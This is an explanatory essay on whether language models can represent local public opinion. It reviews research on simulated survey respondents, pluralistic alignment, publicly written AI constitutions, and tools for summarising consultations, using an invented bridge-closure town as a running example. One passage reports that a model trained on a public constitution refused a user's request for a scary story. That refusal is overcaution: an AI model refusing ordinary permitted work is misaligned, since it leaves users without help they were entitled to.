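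MrP requires the number of residents with each *combination* of traits, which census tables often don't include. A town's tables may show that 15% of adults belong to farm families and 30% are over 65, but not how many adults are in both groups. Researchers usually fill the gap with an assumption. *Bounding MrP* (Marbach, 2026) instead calculates the lowest and highest estimates that fit the published totals. Suppose a regional survey finds 10% support among older members of farm families, 50% among younger members and 60% among everyone else. The estimate for the town would be 58.5% if no adults in farm families were over 65, and 52.5% if all of them were. In two well-known applications, Marbach found the ranges narrow enough to be informative.

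In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) suggest applying poststratification to a language model's predictions for each group. This would produce the invented council's 59% figure without any answers from local residents.

### What general models predict well

The best evidence for general models comes from experiments on how people respond to messages. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They had GPT-4 simulate how such samples would respond to each version of the materials. The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones, and GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of a group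 of people. The correlation stayed high for studies that weren't public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't just have been repeating published results. An earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects.

GPT-4 also overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to the economist Steve Bickley, and was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. A council could reasonably use such a model to help choose between two leaflets about the bridge, but wouldn't learn from it how many residents want the closure. An experimental effect is the difference between two groups' answers, and a model can predict that difference correctly while getting both groups' answers wrong.

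Powdthavee and Geiger tested how well models predict levels of an unusual kind of opinion, people's guesses about what their compatriots would do. A global survey had asked 129,902 people whether they would give 1% of their household income to fight climate change, and what share of their compatriots they thought would. Worldwide, 69% were willing, but people guessed that only 43% were. The models had to predict the guesses for each country.

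Given only a country's name, Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by 7.6 percentage points on average and Llama 4 Maverick by 8.1. Both errors fell to about 5.4 points when the researchers added the share of people in each country who were actually willing to pay. With every available statistic in the prompt, Claude did about as well as an ordinary regression, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by nearly 15 points. The better models made good use of real survey data about a place, which supports supplying local data, but the test doesn't show that they could have replaced the survey that produced the data.

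The wording of the request matters too. Gong and colleagues took 84 policy questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 Americans and sorted the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender. They used persona prompts to have GPT-4o-mini answer 20 times as a member of each group, and direct requests to have it estimate what percentage of the group would choose each option.

Direct requests came closer to the real distribution than the personas did in 77% of the 1,680 combinations of group and question. The personas showed far too little disagreement, and often all 20 gave the same answer. Even with direct requests, the model was less accurate for conservative groups, and its estimates of average opinion were best for moderates. The question and the group partly predicted the size of its errors, which might help a user decide when to pay for a real poll. In the invented town, a clerk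 would do better to ask the model what percentage of farm families support closure than to interview 20 simulated farmers.

### Where the predictions break down

The percentages a model gives can be inaccurate. Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, examined models' daily forecasts of how American voters would rate the 2024 presidential candidates, with no persona in the prompt. All nine model set-ups they could score overstated how many people viewed Kamala Harris favourably. The middle forecast was around 60%, about 10 to 15 points above the polls. Giving the models internet access didn't reliably help, even though national polls were appearing all the time, and few towns have any polls for a model to find.

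Individuals' answers are harder to predict than the overall spread of opinion in a group. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the traits of real respondents and compared the models' answers with those from a lookup table, which returned the most common answer among other people with the same traits. On American social attitudes, the table was right 58.9% of the time and the best model tied with it. On questions about values in 63 countries, the table was right 38.8% of the time, and the models between 17% and 25% when they had to pick one answer. When asked for percentages, the same models reproduced the overall spread of American opinion quite closely. A council that saw only the result for percentages might trust a model with much more than it can do.

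Chen and colleagues also found that the models exaggerated differences between groups. Political views account for about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but about 67% in one model's answers. When the researchers used the simulated answers to find the group with the strongest view on a question, they got the wrong group in half of the American cases and most of the international ones. Larger models were no better in this respect.

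Other research describes the opposite problem. Wang's review summarises a 2025 study by a different Wang and colleagues, which found that prompts naming an identity flatten the differences within a group and can produce what outsiders say about its members instead of what the members say themselves. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) likewise describes earlier work in which the average of the simulated responses resembled the population's, but the responses varied too little.

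Both can be true of the same model. In the invented town, group membership accounts for about 34% of the variation in opinion on the bridge. If a model gave everyone the majority view of their group, that would rise to 100%. The groups would look further apart than they are, and the model would leave out the views of the 1,200 centre residents who oppose closure and the 1,680 commuters who support it. A council looking for a compromise would particularly want to hear from these people because they are the most likely to understand the other side.

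A model can even score well on a group because it gives nearly everyone in it the same answer. *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' answers with Chinese survey responses on whether a rich person deserves better medical services. Three of the models matched low-income respondents only 11% to 14% of the time. The fourth, the Chinese model Qwen2.5, matched them 55% of the time, but it gave the same answer for 99.89% of them.

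Qi and colleagues found no consistent political lean. On abortion, DeepSeek-V3 matched 65% of American Democrats and 40% of Republicans, while GPT-4o matched 22% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans. A council would need to check which way its own model was wrong before applying a standard correction for "AI bias".

### What a place name adds

Persona prompts usually include a place, and Wang (2026) tested what the place name contributes. Two small models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, answered 42 European Social Survey questions in the role of 685 respondents from each of 30 countries. Wang then checked whether the simulated country averages fell in the same order as the real ones.

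When Qwen was given only gender and age, the typical correlation was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. Adding details such as education, income and politics did not consistently improve it, and some made it worse. Within countries, the simulated answers had almost no relation to the actual respondents' answers, with a typical correlation of at most 0.028. Wang concludes that the country's name triggers a general assumption about the country, which the personal details do not change.

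Some of the errors came from how Wang presented the answer scale. The model ranked countries in roughly the reverse of their true order on 11 questions, and on ten of those a higher number meant less agreement. Stating in words what each end of the scale meant largely fixed this. A clerk who asked residents' personas to rate the closure from 1 to 5, without saying which end meant support, could mistake the town's support for opposition, or the reverse.

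Wang also tried a forecast that used no AI, the average of a country's neighbours. It ranked countries about as well as the model did and was much closer on the actual levels, beating the model on 41 of the 42 questions. The equivalent for the bridge would be to look up the results of similar votes in nearby towns.

A country's name appears in a great deal of text, but a model may have learned very little about a town of 12,000 adults. It would then probably rely on what it has learned about the region or the country.

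### How little evidence there is on towns

None of these studies tested a model's account of a single town, and published tests below the national level appear scarce. Powdthavee and Geiger caution that their results may not hold for regions, cities or demographic groups. They cite earlier American research in which the gap between real and perceived support for climate policy ranged from around 10% in some regions to over 30% in others, variation that a national average would not show.

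*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) simulates a national survey of Singapore, so it at least concerns a single city. It identified only one earlier study devoted to Singaporean opinion, which had found simulations more accurate for "young, male, Chinese, and Christian" personas. Singapore has millions of residents and a large presence in English-language media, so success there would be little evidence that a model can represent a farming town.

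Most of the models in these tests are also small or several generations old. Newer ones may well forecast national opinion better. A capable model would probably revise its forecast for the farm families if someone told it that the bridge was their only route, but it can't use that fact if nobody has written it down.

### A check to run before trusting a model on a place

Chen and colleagues propose that anyone using simulated respondents should first test them against real answers and simple non-AI forecasts, and report the results separately for individuals, totals and groups. A council could adapt this test.

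1. Choose several local questions with known answers, from past referendums or properly sampled surveys. They should resemble the coming decision, and the model should be unlikely to have seen the results. A survey on parking charges would be a better test for the bridge than a presidential election.
2. Write down some simple forecasts for comparison, such as national figures weighted to the town's population and the average result in neighbouring towns. If the model can't beat these, the council has no reason to use it.
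3. Decide how large an error is acceptable, both for the whole town and for each group. With a limit of 5 points on the total alone, a forecast like the 59% for the bridge would all but pass. The same limit for farm families would rule it out immediately.
4. Ask the model what percentage of each group would choose each option, and label both ends of any scale in words. Repeat the request several times and with the options in a different order. Keep the exact wording, the model version and a count of refusals.
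5. Compare the forecasts with the real answers one group at a time, starting with whoever has the most to lose. Check the spread as well as the average, because a model that gives the same answer for everyone in a group may have learned nothing about them.
6. Run the requests again with the town's name removed, and then with the name of a different sort of town. When Wang gave Qwen the wrong country, its typical correlation with the respondents' real country fell to 0.34 on questions with an ordinary scale, compared with 0.40 for no country and 0.56 for the right one. If changing the town makes no difference, the forecast contains nothing specific to the place.

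The council needs enough real answers from each group to make the comparison reliable, which is difficult for a group as small as the farm families. Passing the test would also be evidence only about similar questions. A model that did well on parking and library hours could still be badly wrong about the first proposal to cut off somebody's land.

Many towns will have no suitable results to test the model against. The council can still ask the model what objections people might have to closing a bridge, and use the answers to prepare questions for residents. It shouldn't report the model's percentages as local opinion.

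## Collecting a community's views and giving them to a model

The council can fill gaps in a general model's local knowledge by collecting residents' views and giving them to the model. It first has to decide whose views to collect and what to ask, and those choices can change the answer.

### Who counts as the community

The invented town's figures cover its 12,000 adult residents. Suppose another 1,500 people live in a village just beyond the boundary and use the bridge every week, and 90% of them want it kept open. Counting them would cut support for closure from 54% to 49% (6,630 out of 13,500), so a majority would now oppose it. The council can't use a survey to decide whether to count the villagers, because it needs a list of people to survey first.

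Nankya, Mathews and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Community engagement for artificial intelligence health research in Africa* that researchers have no agreed definition of "community". The word can mean people who live near one another, have the same disease or share an ethnicity. Nankya and colleagues add that AI developers can easily avoid defining the community, since they often reuse existing data without meeting anyone. Whoever appears in the data then counts as the community by default. Such data tend to leave out informal workers, and 92% of employed women in sub-Saharan Africa work informally.

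If the council consults only residents, it has a clear list of people to ask but excludes the villagers. Consulting everyone affected comes closer to Habermas's test for a valid rule, but that might include every driver on the road that receives the diverted traffic. Either way, the council can't consult people who will move to the town in ten years. It could ask some participants to argue on their behalf, as long as it doesn't count those arguments as evidence of what anyone wants.

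A group inside the line can also contain a smaller group with different concerns. Suppose 240 of the 1,800 adults in farm families rent their land. They oppose the closure like everyone else across the river, so the poll shows no difference between them and the landowners. But if the council issues farm permits to landowners, the tenants will depend on their landlords for the right to reach their crops. A council that asked the landowners' association for "the farmers' view" might never hear about this problem.

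Somebody needs the authority to draw all these lines. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) takes up the political theorist Jon Elster's point that the authority that would legitimate a founding process can't exist before the founding. A town council is better placed than an AI company because residents elected it and the law sets its boundaries, but the villagers didn't elect it. At a minimum, the council should publish its definition and reasons before it collects any answers, and hear objections from people it has left out.

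### Who gets asked

An open invitation is easy to organize, but it attracts the people with the strongest motive to turn up, as the housing hearings around Boston showed. A lottery avoids that bias but can easily miss a small group. The chance that a lottery for *n* seats entirely misses a group making up a share *p* of the town is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tenants are 2% of adults, so a 40-person lottery would have a 0.98⁴⁰ chance, or about 45%, of including none of them.

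| How the council fills 40 seats | Chance of having no tenant farmer |
|---|---|
| Simple lottery | 45% |
| Lottery in which tenants are half as likely to accept | 67% |
| Lottery with six seats reserved for farm families | 42% |
| Lottery with one seat reserved for tenants | 0% |

Reserving seats for particular groups is called stratified selection. Giving farm families their proportional six seats hardly helps the tenants, because landowners can easily fill all six. Matching the town on age, gender and ethnicity, as organisers often do, wouldn't help either. The council has to know that renting matters, and it may not realise this until someone proposes the permit. It could easily find out by talking to a few people across the river before the draw.

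One tenant can't show how tenants disagree among themselves, and a simple lottery would select two or more only 19% of the time. The council could reserve three seats for tenants, but they would then hold 7.5% of the seats with 2% of the population. That is fine for hearing their reasons but would make a vote count misleading. The council could instead hold a larger lottery, but it would have to draw 149 people to bring the chance of selecting no tenants below 5%. It often makes sense to use a large random survey to estimate how many people hold each view, and a smaller, deliberately varied group to learn their reasons.

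### What to ask them

A tenant who opposes closure could answer the council with a vote, which would add one person to the count against it. They could also give a reason, such as that the permit might go to the landlord, or a principle, such as that nobody should lose access to their work for other people's convenience. Or they could tell a story about the autumn when a landlord locked a gate during a dispute and the crop rotted.

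Votes are easy to count, but they cover only the options on the ballot. Principles can apply to decisions nobody has thought of yet, but people on both sides of the bridge dispute might endorse the same principle. The story about the locked gate is the most informative about what would go wrong with the permit, but one story doesn't show how many tenants have had the same trouble.

A form that asks each adult to type an answer also assumes that people make decisions individually and in writing. Teachers College, Columbia University, in its guidance for reviewers of research in unfamiliar places, tells them to check both assumptions. In some communities, families or whole groups decide together, and people may prefer speech to writing or feel uneasy about signing official-looking documents.

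Transcribing speech helps, but a transcript can leave out the speaker's tone, who was entitled to tell the story, and what everyone in the room already knew. Nankya and colleagues point out that many of Africa's more than 2,000 languages have little written text, and that some communities may not want their languages and traditions captured in artificial systems. In the invented town, the farm families' right of way might rest on a handshake between two grandfathers. A clerk who writes this down should let the families correct the account and ask them whether it may go into the model.

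### Three targets for a pluralistic model

Once the council has its answers, it needs to decide how the model should use them. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model can reflect differing values.

An *Overton pluralistic* model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, either as a set or combined in one reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies the public considers acceptable at a given time. A *steerably pluralistic* model answers faithfully from a specified perspective when asked. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a particular population does.

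| Target | On the bridge | Suitable local task |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Sets out the cases for closure, a permit and an open bridge | Briefing councillors before a hearing |
| Steerable | Answers as a tenant farmer would | Checking a draft permit scheme for problems |
| Distributional | Recommends closure in about 54 of 100 runs | Forecasting a survey or referendum |

A model can succeed at one of these and be useless for another task. If a resident asked the distributional model for advice, they would get a nearly random answer. An Overton model would give that resident a much better answer, but the council wouldn't learn from it how many people held each view unless someone included the numbers.

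The Overton target also requires deciding which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths" of the population would agree. A view held by 2% of a town may fail the second test, so a council that relied on popularity alone could exclude the tenants again. If the council admits every view, it may give a baseless claim as much prominence as a serious one. For the steerable target, the main danger is stereotyping, since the single description "a tenant farmer" covers 240 people.

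Ordinary chatbot training seems to move models away from the distributional target. Sorensen and colleagues compared early models' answers with survey answers, before and after developers trained the models to be helpful. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For American survey answers, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the larger of two Llama 2 models and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma. These models are old, but the result is a reason not to assume that a more polished chatbot represents a population better.

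### Prompts, documents and training

The simplest way to give a model the town's views is to put them in the prompt, with instructions on how to use them. This doesn't change the model's internal values, so the effect lasts only as long as the text is there. Anyone can read the instructions, and the clerk can correct a misquoted tenant in a minute. But the model still fills every gap from its training. If the prompt is only "consider farmers' concerns", the model may assume those concerns are noise and crop prices.

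When there is too much material for a prompt, the council can keep it in a searchable collection. In retrieval-augmented generation, software turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the passages closest to the question and adds them to the prompt. The model stays the same, and officials can check which passages it received. But the search may miss the tenant's story because the story never uses the word "permit", and it can't find an agreement that nobody wrote down. Any skew in the collection also carries over to the passages retrieved. In the invented online record described earlier, 552 of 682 comments opposed closure. If the software retrieved five of them at random, all five would oppose closure about 35% of the time.

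Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on examples from the community, which adjusts its parameters so that similar answers become more likely. Developers no longer need to supply the examples with each request, but nobody can inspect the model to read what it has learned. If a resident withdraws a statement, the clerk can delete it from a prompt or document collection immediately, but removing its influence from a fine-tuned model may require retraining.

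Fine-tuning on people's preferences also depends on the options they were given. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Most of the questions contrasted secular values with traditional ones, and self-expression with economic and physical security. Preferences varied widely within every country. The 21 models the researchers tested almost always gave secular, self-expressive answers in English, and these answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

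People usually choose between replies that a model wrote. With ordinary sampling, a set of four included a traditional reply only 15% of the time on average. In the other sets, a person who wanted a traditional reply could not choose one, so the data would not record that preference. Similarly, if a model offered the town four slightly different closure plans, no resident could show that they wanted the bridge open.

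Zhang and colleagues found a simple remedy, which was to ask one model to write four replies together that "represent diverse values". Traditional replies then appeared in 60% of sets. Several fine-tuning methods had barely shifted a model towards a chosen value when trained on the usual replies. When the same methods used the more varied replies, the retrained model's answers beat the original's in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. An AI judge both picked the preferred replies and scored the results, so this is evidence that varied replies make values easier for a model to learn, but not that people liked the retrained models.

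Meta then used this approach to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Participants explained their choices in 44% of the comparisons. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same replies, so researchers can study disagreement directly. A council could copy the method, but it can't learn what people in its town think from this dataset.

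Other researchers train for the Overton target. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts two designs. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, collects answers from several community-specific models and has another model summarise them. The newer method trains a single small model to produce the range of views itself. Modular Pluralism would let the farm families maintain their own model, but the summariser could still leave out that model's answers.

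### A constitution written by the public

In Constitutional AI, developers write down the principles they want a model to follow. The model first revises its own replies in light of those principles and learns from the revisions. In a second round of training, an AI system uses the principles to judge which replies are better, replacing human ratings. This training changes the model's internal values, as other fine-tuning does, but anyone can still read and dispute the principles.

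Anthropic, which developed the method, worked with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project to see whether the public could write the principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, matched to the population on age, gender, income and geography. They couldn't match on race because the survey company didn't track it, and they screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI.

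On a version of the voting platform Polis, participants contributed 1,127 statements about how an AI chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicate, offensive, irrelevant or incomprehensible statements, leaving 275. Software sorted the voters into two opinion groups, and each statement's score was the share agreeing in one group multiplied by the share agreeing in the other. A statement that 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with would score 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. After merging similar statements, the researchers had 75 principles.

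They trained one model on this public constitution and another on Anthropic's own, keeping everything else the same. The two models performed almost identically in language and mathematics, and people who used both found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. The difference was especially large for disability, which the public constitution mentioned and Anthropic's did not.

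On political questions, however, the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined more often to give opinions. The public had asked for an unbiased AI, and an unbiased AI doesn't answer a political survey as the public would. So a constitution can record how people want a chatbot to behave without recording what they think about anything else. If the invented town wrote one, the resulting model might be fair about the bridge but have no information about who needs it.

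The selection rule also removed some of the most important disagreements. It rejected one statement that AI should put the common good above individual rights and another that AI should put individual liberty above collective welfare, because neither had enough support in both groups. The public constitution doesn't address this conflict, which is much the same as the one over the bridge. Where the adopted principles conflict, Huang and colleagues left the trade-off to the model.

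*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring softens this by requiring support in both groups, but a small minority inside a large group has little effect on the score. Someone who rejects a principle still gets a model trained to follow it.

Training on a principle doesn't ensure that the model applies it sensibly, either. The public constitution included an instruction to choose the "least scary" response, and the resulting model refused a user's request for a scary story. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed each principle. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate this.

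### Later attempts to involve the public

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reported a consultation on the Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four replies to each of several difficult requests. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of an AI model applying the Spec. OpenAI cautions that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how this model read the Spec, so the figure may overstate how well the written rules match people's views.

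After an internal review, the company adopted some of the changes that the answers suggested and rejected or postponed others. It didn't show participants the final proposals, and it focused on preferences they shared, leaving their disagreements for future research. In her 1969 ladder of citizen participation, the planner Sherry Arnstein classed asking people for their views without a commitment to act on them as tokenism. By that standard, a town would also be engaging in tokenism if it fine-tuned a model on residents' answers but let the supplier choose which ones to use.

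Beltoft and colleagues propose a way to keep disagreements in the constitution, using a national Danish model as their example. A provision is *settled* if deliberation produces agreement. It is *contested* if a disagreement about values persists after informed discussion and belongs to an identifiable group. The constitution then includes the minority's wording alongside the majority's, with a record of who proposed it and why. A provision is *underdetermined* if a question is deliberately left for later, for instance because the answer depends on which country's law applies.

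In the bridge town, the provision "a closure must leave every farm a usable route" might be contested. A model could present both the majority's and the minority's versions, use the majority's by default, or refer the question to a person. The same committee would draft both versions, because a separate drafter might write the minority's badly. Someone who objects alone could still be excluded, because a provision counts as contested only when a group objects to it.

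Beltoft and colleagues tested the process only in a computer simulation, with 1,000 citizens and a 50-seat committee. It withstood up to 55% of citizens trying to insert harmful provisions, but half the committee seats belonged to AI developers who were assumed to be honest. When developers held three-quarters of the seats, the process worked however many citizens were malicious, because citizens could no longer outvote the developers. Every provision in the simulation also had a fixed label, harmful or not. Nobody has such a label for whether 1,800 people should lose a road so that others can have quiet streets.

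### Research ethics committees and their records

Research ethics committees, called institutional review boards in the US, already have a duty to know their communities. US rules on their membership address community attitudes. Teachers College explains that some emergency research in which patients can't consent also requires community consultation.

Boards increasingly review studies conducted in places where they aren't based. In 2013, an advisory committee to HHS, the US health department, recommended that these boards use supplementary information such as census data on ethnicity, language and religion. It also wanted special procedures for research involving "discrete and insular communities". A distant board might learn from census data that many residents speak Somali, but not whether they would find a question about family illness intrusive.

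*Development of Application-Specific Large Language Models to Facilitate Research Ethics Review* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each research ethics board its own model. Boards are often slow and inconsistent, and many have no searchable record of their decisions. Developers would fine-tune a model first on regulations and the research ethics literature, then on the board's policies, minutes and past decisions. They would add retrieval so the model could find relevant precedents. The model could check applications for missing information, draft a preliminary review and flag decisions that departed from the board's earlier ones.

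The proposal suits consistency checking very well. Porsdam Mann and colleagues also argue that local records would largely answer the worry that AI ignores local context. That is less convincing, because a board's records mainly contain its members' opinions of applications that researchers chose to submit. They seldom include the views of people who declined to take part in a study or were never asked. Past decisions may also reflect a lawyer's caution, a heavy workload or the views of a chair who retired years ago.

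One test that Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggest is comparing the model's recommendations with past decisions, but those decisions may not match residents' views. Suppose a board approved 90 of its last 100 applications, and residents, if asked, would have objected to 15 of those approvals but agreed with all ten rejections. A model that reproduced every decision would score 100% on this test but match residents' views 85% of the time.

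Habits can also outlast the values behind them. If a board has always insisted on individual signatures, its model would probably mark a plan as defective if it had families give consent together, aloud. Porsdam Mann and colleagues would keep training the model on the differences between its advice and the board's final decisions. That would help the model keep up with the board, but the community's views could change without the change reaching either the board or the model. And if board members begin to defer to the model, their decisions will increasingly confirm its advice.

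A model may match the board's decisions but reach them differently. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared models' decisions and decision processes across several organisational settings. In one setting, models were about equally accurate in their final answers but differed greatly in how well they followed the organisation's process. A board should therefore test which considerations change the model's recommendation, for example by altering only the consent procedure in an application.

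Porsdam Mann and colleagues acknowledge several of these risks. Past records may contain historical inequities, and a model may overlook populations that earlier reviews neglected. Board members may rely on it too much and gradually lose their judgement. Risks in social research, such as damage to someone's reputation, are often subjective, so boards will reasonably differ about them. Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose safeguards including testing for bias, regular audits, feedback from a range of people, training for board members and clear rules about when human judgement takes precedence. They also say the model should give reasons and evidence for its comments, and people should make the difficult judgements and final decisions.

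The abstract of *Chat-IRB?*, as published in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* (2025), calls for pilot studies of language models for institutional review boards and reports no trial of one. A pilot could keep the board's precedents in one collection and recent, dated statements from community members in another. People could then see when the two conflict, which they couldn't do if developers fine-tuned a single model on both.

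### Communities that steer their own models

A company that sells one model everywhere has to give it rules general enough for everyone, which leave out most of what matters in a particular place. Beltoft and colleagues add that a model designed for use everywhere is in practice not fully accountable anywhere. If a community writes the rules itself, it can include local details, see what the model has been told, and change the rules without waiting for the company. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a policy briefing on the American experiment, says the method can be "tailored to specific communities".

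The Collective Intelligence Project has since built a web-based tool that any group can use to write a constitution together. Its *Community Models* describes the tool and an approach that could work with any open-source model, so a group wouldn't need to partner with a large developer.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Model Library* includes a model made by Second Life Project, a community of people returning from long-term imprisonment. Another version of the library lists the groups' goals for their models. One goal, apparently Second Life's, is that the model should always recommend contacting legal help before a parole officer. A general chatbot might well suggest calling the parole officer first, which sounds responsible but could be risky for the person asking. People who have been on parole are much more likely to think of such a rule than a representative sample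 of 1,000 Americans, few of whom would have needed it.

The library documents that groups have made these models, but it doesn't measure whether the models follow their rules or whether most members agree with them. Local control also doesn't protect minorities within the group. If the farm families in the invented town built their own model and the landowners wrote its constitution, the tenants would be no better off.

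## Summarising and combining views without losing minorities

Suppose the invented council receives 400 letters about the bridge, and eight come from tenant farmers who fear that their landlords would control the permits. Nobody wants to read all the letters, so an official asks a language model for a one-page summary. The councillors will learn of the tenants' concern only if the summary includes it.

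### How a summary loses a view

Summarising software often starts by grouping similar letters. Both the tenants and the landowners write about farms, permits and the bridge, so the software may well put all their letters under "farm access". If the model then describes the group by its most typical letter, that letter will be a landowner's.

Even if the tenants' letters get their own theme, it covers only 2% of the total, so a page with room for the six most common themes will probably leave it out. How often a view appears is a reasonable guide to how many people hold it, but not to how badly a decision would hurt them.

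Models also tend to summarise in general terms. "Some residents raised questions about how permits would work" is accurate, but a councillor wouldn't learn from it that a tenant could lose a crop. A model might also give more weight to letters near the start or end of a long file, and the summary might then include or omit the tenants' concerns depending on when they wrote.

Teams that analyse consultations by hand can also lose minority views, because they generally draw up a list of themes from some of the responses and then sort the rest into it. If the council's staff based their list on 50 random letters, there would be a 34% chance that none came from a tenant. Software that processes every letter before proposing themes avoids that particular mistake.

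### Do people recognise their own views?

Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, tested how well 18 models summarise public opinion. They collected written opinions from 3,000 Americans, 300 on each of ten questions. Half the questions were about whether to support something, such as accepting more refugees, and half were open-ended, such as how to improve tipping.

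Five models then summarised batches of these opinions, and 4,500 other people rated the summaries. Each rater wrote down their own opinion, then scored a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected their perspective, how informative and how balanced it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model to predict these ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, and used it to score all 18 summarisers. Their overall averages ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62. Summaries improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, but adding more didn't help.

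To test how well the summaries represented minorities, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked each writer whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. The summaries were worse at representing people who said yes than everyone else. The gap was up to 0.08 for the question on tariffs and about 0.02 for the one on how AI had changed people's lives.

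The researchers also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, such as the claim that tariffs help restart conversations about race. Across all ten questions, these opinions scored about 0.036 lower than the rest, while opinions picked at random differed by only 0.001. The gap was similar for every model, from 0.031 to 0.040, so a stronger model may not be enough to close it.

A gap of 0.036 is about 0.3 points on the raters' five-point scale. The average doesn't show whether every unusual opinion scored slightly lower, which wouldn't matter much, or whether one in ten scored three points lower because the summary left it out. The scoring model's predictions also correlated only at about 0.48 with people's actual ratings, so they are better for comparing averages than for checking whether a summary represented a particular person.

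The two ways of finding minorities overlapped by less than 10% in the people they identified. Many people who felt they were in a minority had written something common, while some with very unusual reasons didn't realise their reasons were unusual. A council therefore can't find all its minority views by asking people whether they hold one.

The order of the opinions did not matter much. Zhu and colleagues checked two models with up to 1,000 opinions and found no consistent advantage for any position in the file.

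### The UK government's Consult tool

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI (i.AI) built a tool called Consult to help sort the responses. Consult first goes through all the responses to a question and proposes a list of themes, which officials can edit. A language model then assigns each response to one or more themes.

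*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes i.AI's own test of Consult on a live Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six officials divided up the responses and corrected Consult's labels. They left the labels unchanged for 60% of the responses, and Consult's average F1 score was 0.76.

An F1 score combines the share of correct themes that the tool found with the share of its assigned themes that were correct. If an official thinks a response belongs under themes A and C, and the tool assigns only A, the tool has found half the themes and made no false assignments, so its F1 score for that response is 0.67. In an earlier trial, two officials who labelled the same responses scored 0.81 against each other, so Consult did nearly as well as a second person. The comparison probably makes Consult look better than it is, because the Scottish officials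 started from its labels and may have left doubtful ones unchanged.

Consult's mistakes were mostly omissions. The officials added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times. They could also label a response "other", if it gave a reason that wasn't on the list, or "no reason given".

| Label | Times Consult used it | Times officials used it |
|---|---|---|
| Other | 47 | 793 |
| No reason given | 1,086 | 723 |

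In about a third of the cases where officials added "other", they also removed "no reason given". Consult had missed a reason that an official could see. In the invented town, that would be like filing the tenants' letters under "opposes closure, no reason given".

Some of the 793 labels were the officials' own mistakes, or marked responses that were simply negative. Looking back, the officials thought that Consult's original long list had included most of the missing themes, and that these were lost when Consult and the officials shortened the list. Editing by people helped in other cases. For example, officials split a single theme about all "protected characteristics" into a separate theme for each one.

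The corrections barely changed the ranking of themes, although they swapped the top two on one question. Makinson and colleagues therefore argue that the corrections had a negligible effect on the headline findings. But a ranking only includes themes on the list, so it can't show what a consultation lost by leaving one off.

The officials took a median of 23 seconds to check each response and said they would prefer not to check them all. The UK government has since announced plans to use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing every response, though they will still review the themes and how Consult sorts responses into them. This could save a lot of time, but officials in Scotland found the missing reasons by reading individual responses. An official who looks only at a dashboard of listed themes is much less likely to notice that one is missing. DSIT's *Consult*, the technology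 department's official record of the tool, describes it as an initial stage that analysts must follow with more detailed work.

### How Polis looks for agreement

A council can avoid some of these problems by having residents respond directly to one another's views. On Polis, people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements. The software groups people who vote alike, then highlights the statements that win support in every group and those that divide the groups.

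Multiplying the clusters' levels of agreement, as in the public constitution experiment, prevents the largest cluster from deciding everything. *Groups and consensus*, the documentation for a similar tool, says the tool gives groups equal weight whatever their size, so smaller ones also have a voice.

A minority benefits from this only if the software puts it in its own cluster. Suppose Polis finds two clusters in the invented town, the 6,480 supporters of closure and the 5,520 opponents. Someone proposes banning heavy vehicles from the bridge, which would stop the tractors. If 90% of the supporters agree, along with all 3,720 opponents outside the farm families, the statement has 67% support among opponents and scores 0.60. That looks like a fairly broad consensus, even though all 1,800 members of farm families disagree. If the software had put them in a third cluster, the score would have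 been zero.

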